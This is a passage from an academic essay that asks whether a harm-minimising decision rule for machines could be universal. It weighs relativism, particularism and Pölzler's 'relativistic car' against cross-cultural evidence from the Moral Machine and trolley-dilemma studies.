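If loss of autonomy counts half as much as distress, withholding has the lower total, at 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If the two count equally, telling has the lower total. Two doctors in different countries could therefore agree on every score in the table and still make opposite choices because they weigh autonomy differently.

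The three criteria aren't enough to choose between the doctor's options. Every option is certain to cause some harm, and no probability is vague, so the options tie on low certainty and on low uncertainty. Only low risk could separate them, but calculating expected harm requires a single severity score, and the harm here is of two kinds. Someone has to supply harm weights, which are numbers that set how much one kind of harm counts against another.

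The cyclist's case also needed weights, although they were easier to miss. Its severity scale scored a death at 100 and the injury from braking in lane at 40, so somebody had already decided that a death is two and a half times as bad as that injury.

Applying the criteria therefore needs a moral assumption, and premise 2 holds only if all societies share that assumption. In any one case, their weights can differ a fair amount without changing the answer. With a weight of w on autonomy, withholding scores 1 + 3w and telling scores 3, so the answer changes at w = 2/3. Societies with weights of 0.7 and 1 would both tell the patient. But the threshold varies from case to case. If withholding reduced the patient's autonomy by 2 points instead of 3, the threshold would be w = 1, and the society with a weight of 0.7 would withhold. Societies would need nearly the same weights to keep getting the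 same answers over many different dilemmas.

#### Whether this is still one rule

The two doctors are given the same description of the options but choose differently, so they are following different decision rules. They share a formula with a blank in it, which is not a complete rule until somebody fills in the blank.

A defender could restore the single rule by making the weight one of the inputs, as in "minimise total harm, using the weights of the society in which the patient lives". This rule gives the two doctors different answers because they apply different weights. It could still be correct everywhere. Kagan argues in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that if what people may do depends on the code of their society, there is still an objective fact about what any given person may do. But the revised rule adds a moral assumption, that a society's weights ought to govern what happens to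 its patients, and anyone who thinks that autonomy matters fully everywhere will reject that assumption.

The rule might instead use the patient's own weights. This has some appeal because losing control over their last months is worse for some people than for others, just as penicillin is more dangerous for some. But letting the patient's preferences decide already treats the patient's autonomy as very important, and relatives who believe the decision belongs to the family would object. It is also hard to ask patients how much they would want to know about a fatal illness without revealing that they have one.

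### Universal, exceptionless and context-blind rules

Two doctors may follow one complete rule, with the same weights, and still give different answers because their patients' circumstances differ. Suppose both count autonomy fully, but the second doctor's patient is severely depressed, so telling would cause distress of 5 instead of 3. Telling then scores 5 and withholding scores 4, so the second doctor withholds.

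The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of relativism uses polygamy as a similar example. Someone who judges acts by their consequences might hold that polygamy is right in one society, where it works out well, and wrong in another, where it works out badly. Both judgements could be true for everyone. A relativist claims instead that "polygamy is right" is true relative to one society and false relative to the other because the two societies have different fundamental values.

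A universal rule can allow for differences in context. In *Universalism in ethics*, the philosopher O'Neill (1998) explains that critics accuse universal principles of either being too abstract to guide anybody or imposing the same conduct on everyone regardless of the situation. No principle can have both faults at once, and O'Neill thinks a good one can avoid both. For example, "Pay your debts" applies to everyone but leaves open how to repay.

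A universal rule can have exceptions. "Breaking a promise counts against an action" can hold for everyone even though people should sometimes break promises. A rule without exceptions can also require different actions in different circumstances. For example, a driver who always goes slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see will slow down in fog.

This defence of universal principles is less useful to the three-criteria proposal than it appears. O'Neill's principles limit what people may do, and people use judgement to choose among the actions that remain. A vehicle's software has to pick one action, so its designers must write that judgement into the rule too. In the diagnosis case, that means choosing the weight.

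Universalists also disagree about who "everyone" is. O'Neill contrasts Cicero, who held that one eternal law binds Rome, Athens and all other nations, with Plato's character Meno, for whom men, women, children and slaves have different virtues. Jeremy Bentham thought that any creature that can suffer has moral standing. Anyone designing a rule to minimise harm has to decide whose harm counts. Requiring the rule to apply to everybody doesn't settle, for example, whether an injured dog adds to the total.

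### The argument from disagreement

If societies do use different harm weights, a relativist has a ready explanation, which is that no weight is correct for all of them. The usual argument for relativism starts from moral disagreement. Drawing on several philosophers' versions, it can be set out like this:

1. Societies disagree deeply and widely about what is right.
2. Many of these disagreements would remain if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well.
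3. If a single moral truth settled them, people who knew the facts and reasoned well would tend to find it and agree.
4. So no single moral truth settles them.
5. Moral judgements still have some authority, and the best explanation is that they are true relative to a society's standards.

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the first part in 1977. He knew that scientists also disagree, and he did not conclude from this that there are no scientific facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes his reason for treating moral disagreement differently. He held that scientific disagreement comes from speculation on inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes seem to reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He found this more plausible than the idea that whole societies perceive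 objective values, most of them badly.

Mackie was not a relativist. He argued that there are no objective values, and most philosophers take him to have denied moral truth altogether, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes that reading. His explanation also leaves a gap, since monogamy might still be right even if people approve of it because they practise it. Premise 3 fills this gap by adding that if there were a moral truth, people in good conditions would find it.

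Gilbert Harman gave a different argument for relativism. He argued that telling people they ought to do something implies that they have a reason that could motivate them to do it. People are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave, so the judgement applies only to parties to that agreement. On this view, the doctor who withholds the news may be doing nothing wrong if her society's agreement does not require her to share it. Many philosophers reply that a duty can bind people who have no motive to fulfil it. Also, if a few powerful people dictated the terms, the others may have been prudent to agree, but it is hard to see why the terms would bind them morally.

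David Wong's version is the most relevant to the two doctors. He thinks human nature limits which moralities can be true. A true morality has to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and because people are partly self-interested, it will include some principle of returning good for good. More than one morality can be true within these limits, and true moralities often share values, such as individual rights and social utility, but give them different priorities. Similarly, the two doctors both care about distress and autonomy and disagree only about how much weight to give each. If Wong is right, the criteria for a good decision could be universal even though their weights vary.

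### How universalists reply

Universalists can deny that the disagreement is as deep as premise 1 suggests. People may share a moral principle but apply it in different circumstances or disagree about the facts. Two people who argue about the death penalty may both want fewer murders and disagree only about whether executions deter them. If one of the doctors believes that bad news shortens patients' lives, the doctors have a medical disagreement, which a good study could settle without anyone changing a moral view.

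Universalists respond to premise 2 by pointing to self-interest, prejudice and a lack of systematic reflection. Derek Parfit suggested that it was too early to expect agreement even among philosophers, because people have reasoned about morality independently of religion for only a relatively short time.

The evidence for premise 2 is thin. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of North America in the 1950s and found differences between their basic moral attitudes and those of white Americans that he could not explain by different factual beliefs. More recently, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have cited research on a "culture of honor" in the American South, where some white communities permit harsh responses even to minor insults. Doris and his colleagues see no factual mistake that would explain the difference from the North, but they call their conclusion tentative. A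 universalist could reply that neither side in these disagreements has tried hard enough to make its moral beliefs coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement, any confident estimate of how much disagreement would survive in ideal conditions is premature, because philosophers have not settled what counts as a shortcoming.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt. People once disagreed about the age of the Earth, but their disagreement did not affect how old it was. Moral truths might be equally independent of opinion and harder to discover. However, a moral truth that nobody can discover cannot help anyone make a decision, such as which weight to program into a medical system. Most universalists therefore claim only that people can discover some moral truths in favourable conditions.

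A person could accept premises 1 to 4 but conclude that contested moral judgements are not true at all. To reach premise 5, a relativist has to say whose standards matter and why, because a doctor, for example, may belong to a religion and a nation with opposite views. If a society's standards are the ones that matter, a dissident who condemns slavery in a slave-owning society seems to be mistaken, and abolition looks like a change but not an improvement. Relativists can answer that American abolitionists appealed to values their society already held, but it isn't obvious that every case of moral progress fits this pattern.

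Philosophers also disagree about relativism, and the disagreement shows no sign of ending. If lasting disagreement about morality means that moral claims are true only relative to some standards, then relativism would also be true only relative to some standards. To avoid this conclusion, relativists would have to show that people can rationally settle disputes about the nature of morality even though they can't settle fundamental moral disputes.

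The argument therefore falls well short of proving relativism, but disagreement can still reduce confidence in a moral belief. Sarah McGrath (2008) argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and there is no more reason to think that person is mistaken than to think the believer is. A designer who sets the weight on autonomy at 0.5, knowing that equally well-informed people would set it at 1, might have the right number, but on McGrath's principle she doesn't know that she does. Some philosophers reject the principle and think it can be reasonable to stand firm. Even if it is sound, it applies only to questions on which opinion is fairly evenly divided. Almost everyone agrees that pain is bad, so the principle casts little doubt on the idea that a machine should count harm, but it casts much more doubt on particular weights.

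### Particularism

Universalists and relativists can both believe in moral rules and disagree only about how widely those rules apply. Moral particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, doubt that morality consists of rules at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their central idea, the holism of reasons: a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it.

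The same fact seems able to support different beliefs in different situations. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. A reason against an action can also become a reason for it. The illegality of an act usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

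The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* distinguishes absolute principles, which determine whether an action is right or wrong overall, from contributory principles, which establish only that some feature always counts for or against it. According to the entry, Ross had already given up on absolute principles but seems to have kept contributory ones. Dancy questions both kinds.

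The three criteria rely on contributory principles, such as that a higher probability of harm always counts against an option. A particularist could offer punishment as a counterexample. When a court fines a company for poisoning a river, it intends the fine to hurt. A fine that is certain to hurt the company may be better than one it will probably avoid paying, but the low-certainty criterion favors the second. The defender could restrict the criteria to undeserved harm. But no sensor can measure desert, and societies may disagree about who deserves what, so this restriction adds another moral assumption to those the defender must explain away to support premise 2.

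One difficulty for particularism is that some considerations do seem to count the same way every time. It is hard to imagine a case in which an innocent child's suffering counts in favour of an action. Dancy's view allows for a few such fixed reasons and denies only that morality depends on them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a chief motive for the view is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history without finding any that command wide agreement. But this is evidence about which principles philosophers accept, and they may have rejected a correct one.

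Critics also say that people need principles to know what to expect from one another. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's 2004 book, quotes his answer that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without principles of rationality. His answer is less reassuring about a machine. People have a lifetime's experience of human judgement, but a regulator who must approve a vehicle before anyone drives it will want to know what it will do.

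Engineers also cannot simply copy human judgement into a rule. O'Neill notes that particularists and universalists have both found it difficult to explain how judgement works. A machine could perhaps learn from many cases that people had judged, which might suit a particularist, but it would then no longer be choosing by three explicit criteria.

### The relativistic car

If nobody can say which weights are correct, a manufacturer could let each society supply its own. Pölzler explores this idea for automated vehicles in *The Relativistic Car* (2021). He observes that nearly everyone who writes about the ethics of accidents involving these vehicles has tacitly assumed universalism.

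Pölzler's main example is a car whose brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill a boy who is crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill an adult who is crossing with the signal. A relativistic car does what most people in the society where it is being driven believe is right, regardless of the beliefs of the manufacturer's society or the owner's. If the survey data that Pölzler uses are accurate, the car should give less weight to the boy's youth after crossing from Russia into China.

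Pölzler accepts that traffic law covers most driving decisions, but lawmakers can't anticipate every accident. When he wrote, driverless cars had been carrying passengers in Phoenix, Arizona, for over a year, and no law specified which of the two pedestrians they should hit.

#### The case for local settings

Pölzler thinks relativism is plausible enough to take seriously, but he doesn't claim to know it is true. Much of his case is therefore practical. He predicts that people will be quicker to buy and support automated cars that share their moral beliefs. Since human error causes the overwhelming majority of road accidents, introducing these cars sooner would save lives.

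A universalist can accept all of this, because a universal duty to save lives is a reason to use local settings if they save lives. The prediction is also about what people will accept, so it doesn't show that the local answer is right.

Pölzler's second practical point is that cars are safest when they behave consistently. If cars in a pile-up ran different algorithms, some might swerve towards the boy and others towards the adult, and both might die. Relativistic cars avoid this because all cars in a society run the same algorithm. Pölzler acknowledges that cars running one algorithm worldwide would do at least as well, so the point only answers an objection to relativistic cars.

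He also argues that the relativistic car reduces moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral principles are correct. A universalist designer has to choose between utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest overall well-being, and many rival theories, while a relativist designer only has to find out what people in the society believe. But this reduces uncertainty only if relativism is true. A designer who is unsure about relativism, as Pölzler is, still has to ask whether the majority might be wrong.

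Finally, a few countries will make most of the cars. If every car follows one algorithm, those countries may in effect impose their moral views on everyone else, which Pölzler calls moral colonialism. He expects this could anger the public and lead some societies to delay or refuse automated cars. The worry is serious, and local settings don't remove it entirely, because a national majority can still impose its views on minorities.

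An article in Communications of the ACM argues that a carmaker might lack the authority to decide who is put at risk, even if its algorithm were correct or matched what most people believe. In the same way, a private company might have no right to regulate how much meat people eat, even if everyone agreed that eating meat is wrong.

Pölzler also draws too sharp a contrast between the two kinds of car. He describes universalist cars as behaving in roughly the same way wherever they drive, within local law, but a universal rule does not require uniform behaviour. A car that minimises expected harm everywhere might take fewer risks where the nearest hospital is three hours away, because an injury there is more likely to be fatal. It could also allow for local habits, such as whether pedestrians expect cars to stop for them.

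#### The problems Pölzler admits

The most obvious objection to simple relativism is that if a society wanted its cars to favour white people over people of colour, or men over women, the cars ought to do so. Pölzler prefers to answer this by setting limits, as Wong does, so that local beliefs decide only within bounds that human nature sets for everyone. This deals with the objection by adopting part of universalism, and somebody still has to decide where the limits are.

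Pölzler considers misuse a more serious practical worry. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge who led a German commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, has suggested that China could program cars to spare people with high scores in its social-credit system. Rich people might also bribe officials or manufacturers to protect their families. A universal algorithm could also be tampered with, but Pölzler concedes that local settings increase the risk. Frequent updates would make illegitimate changes harder to spot, and whoever runs the surveys could word the questions to get the result they want.

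Relativists also have yet to agree on the definitions this idea needs. A car might need only two settings for how much weight to give youth if a "society" is a large cultural region, but hundreds if Bavaria and South Carolina each count as one. The designers would have to decide whether a simple majority is enough and whether a first reaction counts as a belief or only a considered view does.

Pölzler says that good data on what people believe would require representative samples instead of internet volunteers, repeated surveys as opinions change, and more realistic scenarios than a choice between two deaths. Collecting it could therefore be nearly as contentious as deciding what is right.

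Pölzler thinks the relativistic car has practical advantages over a universalist one and is worth exploring further, perhaps combined with some universal limits, but he does not endorse it. Its distinctive feature, changing its settings at a border, matters only if majorities in different societies hold different moral beliefs about the same accident.

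## How moral judgements differ and agree between cultures

Premise 3 was that people everywhere prefer options that are lower on the three criteria. This is partly a claim about attitudes to odds and partly a moral claim that people in every society want the option that does the least harm, and that nothing else, such as who gets hurt or how, matters more to them. Psychologists and anthropologists have collected a lot of evidence relevant to the moral claim, although none of them set out to test this rule.

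### The Moral Machine

The largest study concerns automated vehicles. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed decisions from a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and required them to choose which of two groups of characters it should kill and which it should spare. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

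The characters came from a set of 20, including a baby, an elderly man, an athlete, a homeless person, a doctor and a dog. Each session had 13 scenarios: two each on species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and one that was completely random. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the software combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on average, whatever the others were.

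They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing the younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older ones. Since one group or the other had to die, visitors spared the young in about 75% of choices and the old in about 25%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured people who crossed legally and people of higher status. Their preferences for women, fit people, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course were weaker.

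The preference for saving more lives supports the proposal. If every death has the same severity, the option that kills fewer people has the lower expected harm, and most visitors chose it. The preference for saving the young is harder to reconcile with the proposal, because the three criteria don't use age. A defender could count years of life lost as part of the severity of a death, but that is a choice about how to weight harms, and some official guidance would forbid it. For example, the German ethics commission's ninth rule prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers who adopt such a rule to expect a strong backlash when a vehicle sacrifices children.

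The experiment also tested only one of the three criteria, low risk. Every character was certain to live or certain to die, and the car never mistook an adult for a child, so the options never differed in the probability of harm or in how precisely that probability was known. According to the supplement to Awad and colleagues' paper, death was the only harm in these scenarios, so the results don't show how people would weigh a death against several injuries.

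### Differences of direction and differences of strength

A preference changes direction between two countries if most people in one would spare group A and most people in the other would spare group B. It changes only in strength if most people in both countries would spare group A, but the majorities differ in size. A change in strength is harmless as long as only one consideration is at stake, because the same setting would suit both majorities.

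Suppose, though, that a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. In one country, people give 3 points to saving an extra life and 2 points to sparing a child, so the car should spare the two elderly people. In another, they give 2 points to the extra life and 3 to the child, so the car should spare the child. People in both countries prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, and saving the young to saving the old, yet they want the car to do opposite things. The choice depends on the relative weight of the two preferences, much as whether the doctor should tell the patient depended on the weight given to autonomy.

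To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents each and grouped them by how similar their nine preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets and unusually strong preferences for women and fit people. The preference for people who crossed legally was about the same in all three clusters.

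These look mostly like differences in strength. The clearest hint of a difference in direction is that visitors preferred to spare women in "nearly" all countries, which suggests that in a few they didn't. The size of the differences is harder to judge, because the researchers standardised the scores before comparing the clusters. A standardised score shows how far a country is from the average relative to the spread among countries, so a small gap would look large if all the countries were close together.

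The researchers thought the split between individualistic and collectivistic cultures might be an obstacle to universal machine ethics. People in collectivistic cultures had weaker preferences for saving the greater number and for saving the young. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If both preferences are weaker by the same proportion, the ratio between them is the same in both kinds of culture, and so is the right setting for a machine choosing between one child and two elderly people. Separate correlations for each preference can't show whether the proportions are the same.

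Some of the differences matched people's circumstances. In countries with weaker legal institutions, visitors were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and in countries with more economic inequality they favoured high-status characters more. This fits Mackie's view that moral codes reflect ways of life.

The researchers looked for differences within countries among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences or had a sizeable effect on their strength. For example, both men and women preferred to spare female characters, though the preference was stronger among women. These are group averages, and individuals still disagreed a lot. About a quarter of the choices between younger and older characters spared the older ones, although sometimes that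 may have been because the younger ones were jaywalking.

Visitors to the site selected themselves, which is an obvious weakness of the data. A country's score could be based on as few as 101 people who had come across a viral website. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the clusters resemble earlier maps of world cultures, and that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its visitors' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is decent evidence that the differences between countries are real, but weaker evidence about the level of support in any one country. If the site attracted people who were unusually keen on saving the greater number, every country's figure could be too high while the order of the countries stayed the same.

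### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine had no direct way to say that a feature should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. About half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose would save the women, while 97.9% of those with the extra option chose equal treatment.

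When asked about age, about 80% of those who could choose the extra option did so, saying that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally. The extra option was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

These results are probably the best support for the moral part of premise 3. The three-criteria rule depends on how many people an option would hurt and how badly, regardless of who they are, which is close to what these respondents wanted. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age and gender. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

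The Moral Machine team disputed part of this. In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noted that the options for choosing a group contained the word "kill", while the option for equal treatment did not. They argued that an option to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately would have described equal treatment just as accurately, but fewer people would have picked it. Bigman and Gray had already tried a wording that mentioned killing in every option. Equal treatment remained popular, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

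The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after judging their scenarios, had set a slider for each of the nine preferences. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and it was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status. The result for status contradicted the users' earlier choices, which had favoured executives over homeless people. But most users still leaned clearly towards saving the young and people who crossed legally. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's choices, which may have kept some users' settings closer to those choices, although more than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

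The two teams agree that people want to save more lives and do not, on reflection, want cars to consider sex or status, but they disagree about age. Fault is also a difficulty for the proposed three-criteria rule, which ignores who is to blame for an accident. With the revised wording, 53.1% of Bigman and Gray's American respondents would still spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, so their data can't show whether equal treatment would be as popular in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil.

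### Sacrificing one person to save five

Trolley cases vary how a harm happens but keep the number of deaths the same. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented three of these cases to 70,000 volunteers in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In each, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people.

- **Switch:** a man can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person.
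- **Loop:** the side track leads back to the five, but the body of the one person on it will stop the car.
- **Footbridge:** the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

The three-criteria rule gives the same answer in every case. Low risk is the only criterion that distinguishes the options, as when Sophie considers refusing to choose. One death is less harm than five, so the man should divert the car or push.

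Averaged over the countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. This order is one of the best-documented moral universals, and it counts against premise 3, because people everywhere distinguished between cases that the rule treats as identical. Footbridge is harder to accept, probably because the man uses the victim's death to save the others and has to use physical force.

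Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested these explanations in a new and more diverse sample. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in all 45 countries in the study were more willing to sacrifice someone in Switch than in Footbridge. Bago and colleagues found the effect of physical force in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. An earlier American study had found that the effects of force and intention depend on each other. The evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern countries, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

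#### Majorities that disagree

The order was universal, but the levels of support varied. The table combines figures for the 42-country study, taken from the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), with results from an earlier survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, who used random samples of about 1,000 people.

| Sample | Would sacrifice one in Switch | Would sacrifice one in Footbridge |
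|---|---|---|
| 42-country average (volunteers) | 81% | 51% |
| Germany (volunteers) | 82% | 49% |
| China (volunteers) | 58% | 32% |
| United States (random sample) | 81% | 39% |
| China (random sample) | 52% | 22% |

In Switch, a majority in both Germany and China would divert the car, but the size of the majority differs. In Footbridge, the majority choice itself differs between some countries. In Vietnam, 66% would push, while in China about two-thirds would not. A machine that always minimised deaths would therefore agree with most Vietnamese volunteers in this case and disagree with most Chinese ones. German volunteers are split about evenly, so the machine would go against about half of them whether or not it pushed.

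Awad and colleagues estimate from an optional survey that 75% of their volunteers were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. In the table, Chinese volunteers were more willing than the random sample to sacrifice someone in both cases, by 6 and 10 points. The surveys took place years apart and asked the questions differently, so differences between the samples may not fully explain the gap, but the volunteer figures could easily overstate support for minimising deaths.

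A country is also only a rough proxy for a culture. Many earlier studies compared Americans with Chinese or Japanese people and treated the gap as one between West and East. Awad and colleagues found that Americans are among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese people are among the least willing in Asia, so these comparisons probably exaggerated the gap. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) similarly cautions that results from Russia, which shares some collectivist features with East Asia, do not apply directly to China or Japan.

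Small-scale societies also differ in how much they favour the greater good. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more among a farming population in Nicaragua. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good.

#### Reputation as an explanation

Part of the variation may reflect how people want to appear. In Western studies, people who endorse sacrificing someone seem less trustworthy to others. Looking untrustworthy does more harm in a society where it is hard to make new friends, so people there may avoid the opinion or learn not to hold it. Awad and colleagues tested this idea using relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. People in societies with higher relational mobility were more willing to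 sacrifice someone, with correlations of 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the link held after controlling for individualism, wealth and religiosity. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between individualism and people's answers.

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with similar results. Researchers at University College London gave versions of Switch and Footbridge to 94 English and 94 Chinese people. Participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable, then how likely they were to make it themselves. Both groups were less willing to make the sacrifice than their estimates of its acceptability would suggest. The two groups' estimates were similar, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act, mainly in Switch. The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants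 gave more weight to the people who would disapprove, but call this idea speculative. The samples were small and differed in age (27 on average for the Chinese group and 40 for the English one), and the overall difference between the cultures was not statistically significant.

One result of this experiment does fit the three-criteria rule. Participants were about as willing to sacrifice one person when the trolley would cause severe but temporary injuries as when it would kill. A rule that minimises expected harm requires the sacrifice in both versions, because five injuries are worse than one, just as five deaths are worse than one.

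### Intentions and mistakes

In trolley cases, people judge what someone should do before anyone is hurt. They also judge choices afterwards, and a machine that relies on probabilities will sometimes make a sensible choice that turns out badly. Whether people accept such a machine may depend on whether they excuse reasonable mistakes or judge by results.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, studied how far people in ten societies excuse mistakes. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Participants heard short stories about wrongdoing. In one, a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing it is poisonous or believing it is safe. In another, a man takes a bag from a market, either on purpose or because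 it looks like his own.

People in Los Angeles almost completely excused a justified mistake, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some places, participants judged the man who poisoned the water by mistake as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as one who did it knowingly. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the emphasis on intentions in industrialised societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than an inherent feature of human moral judgement.

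Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, deny that these results mean some societies simply care less about what a wrongdoer was thinking. In the 2016 data, every society accepted some reasons for hitting another man, including self-defence. Societies' differences over how bad each kind of act was also accounted for about twice as much of the variation as their differences over intentions.

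Barrett and Saxe give an example from Madagascar, where many people believe that incest brings failed crops and child deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same people distinguish sharply between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and compensation, and killing it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and a punitive fine. Western legal systems also hold people liable for some harms they neither wanted nor foresaw.

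If this is right, a designer whose car changed its settings at the border could not represent a society's view of intentions with one number, because the number would have to vary with the kind of wrong. The three criteria avoid this problem by leaving intentions out, but people may still care about intentions. Suppose an automated vehicle brakes in lane on a sound estimate of the risks and the cyclist dies anyway. People in Los Angeles might excuse this as a reasonable mistake, while people in some of the other societies might judge the vehicle by the death. This is a guess, because the participants judged humans, and people may hold machines to a different standard.

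### Shared values that can conflict

Researchers have also looked for agreement in what people praise. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

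The researchers searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about these behaviours, and every one they found was positive. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in every region of the world. Curry told Quartz, for its article *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

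This is good evidence against the view that societies have nothing moral in common. It gives much less support to a rule that has to settle dilemmas, because knowing that people approve of both loyalty and fairness does not show which they would put first. Curry and colleagues say that dilemmas arise when forms of cooperation conflict. They expect people to disapprove of a cooperative act only when it obstructs a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. That makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can explain an apparent counterexample by finding a larger form of cooperation that the act obstructed. It also leaves open how to measure which form of cooperation is larger.

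Avoiding harm is not one of the seven values, and some of them conflict with a rule that counts everyone's injuries equally. Helping family and favouring one's own group both mean giving some people's interests more weight. A parent who rescues her own child instead of two strangers may be acting on a value that people praise in every region of the world, but she fails to minimise harm. Revenge conflicts with the rule even more directly, because the purpose of revenge is to hurt someone. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier survey of ethnographic records in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it.

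A defender could reply that nobody wants a public machine to take revenge or protect its owner's relatives. People may well want more impartiality from a car or a hospital system than from a parent. The Moral Machine offers a little support for this, since visitors slightly preferred sparing pedestrians to sparing passengers. However, visitors were never told that any of the characters were their relatives.

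### What widespread acceptance would show

The evidence supports a narrower claim than premise 3. When two options differ only in how many people they kill, majorities in very different countries tend to choose fewer deaths. Most people in most of the places researchers have studied would probably accept a machine that did the same. Support falls when the machine would have to use somebody's death as a means of saving others. Many people also want fault, and perhaps age, to count.

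This may be enough for vehicles in many cases, since a car will rarely save people by using someone else's body as a barrier. But the defender wants one complete rule for every dilemma, and the studies give little reason to think that people anywhere would accept harm as the only consideration. The studies also contain almost nothing about low certainty and low uncertainty.

Even if everyone accepted the rule, that would not settle whether it is correct. A universalist could treat the widespread preference for saving more lives as some evidence of a moral truth, because people in very different circumstances have arrived at the same answer. The same reasoning would then apply to the reluctance to push in Footbridge. The figures in the 42-country study are compatible with two explanations of that reluctance. Someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters has to dismiss it as a quirk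 of human psychology, perhaps an instinctive aversion to using force, while someone who believes in individual rights will say that people everywhere have noticed a real moral difference.

Acceptance of such sacrifices can also change without any change in the arguments. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that willingness to sacrifice someone in cases like Footbridge has risen steadily over recent decades, to between about 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

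*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports evidence from five small-scale and two large-scale societies that people condemn a wrong less severely when it happened long ago or far away, or when local authorities consider it acceptable. If people judge machines' decisions the same way, a government could make people more willing to accept the three-criteria rule by certifying it, whether or not the rule was correct.

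## How attitudes to risk and uncertainty differ between countries

The other half of premise 3 is about odds. If people everywhere prefer options that are lower on the three criteria, then people in different countries should rank uncertain options in roughly the same way, and that ranking should roughly match the one the criteria produce. Economists have collected evidence on both points by offering lotteries to people in dozens of countries.

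### Measuring attitudes with lotteries

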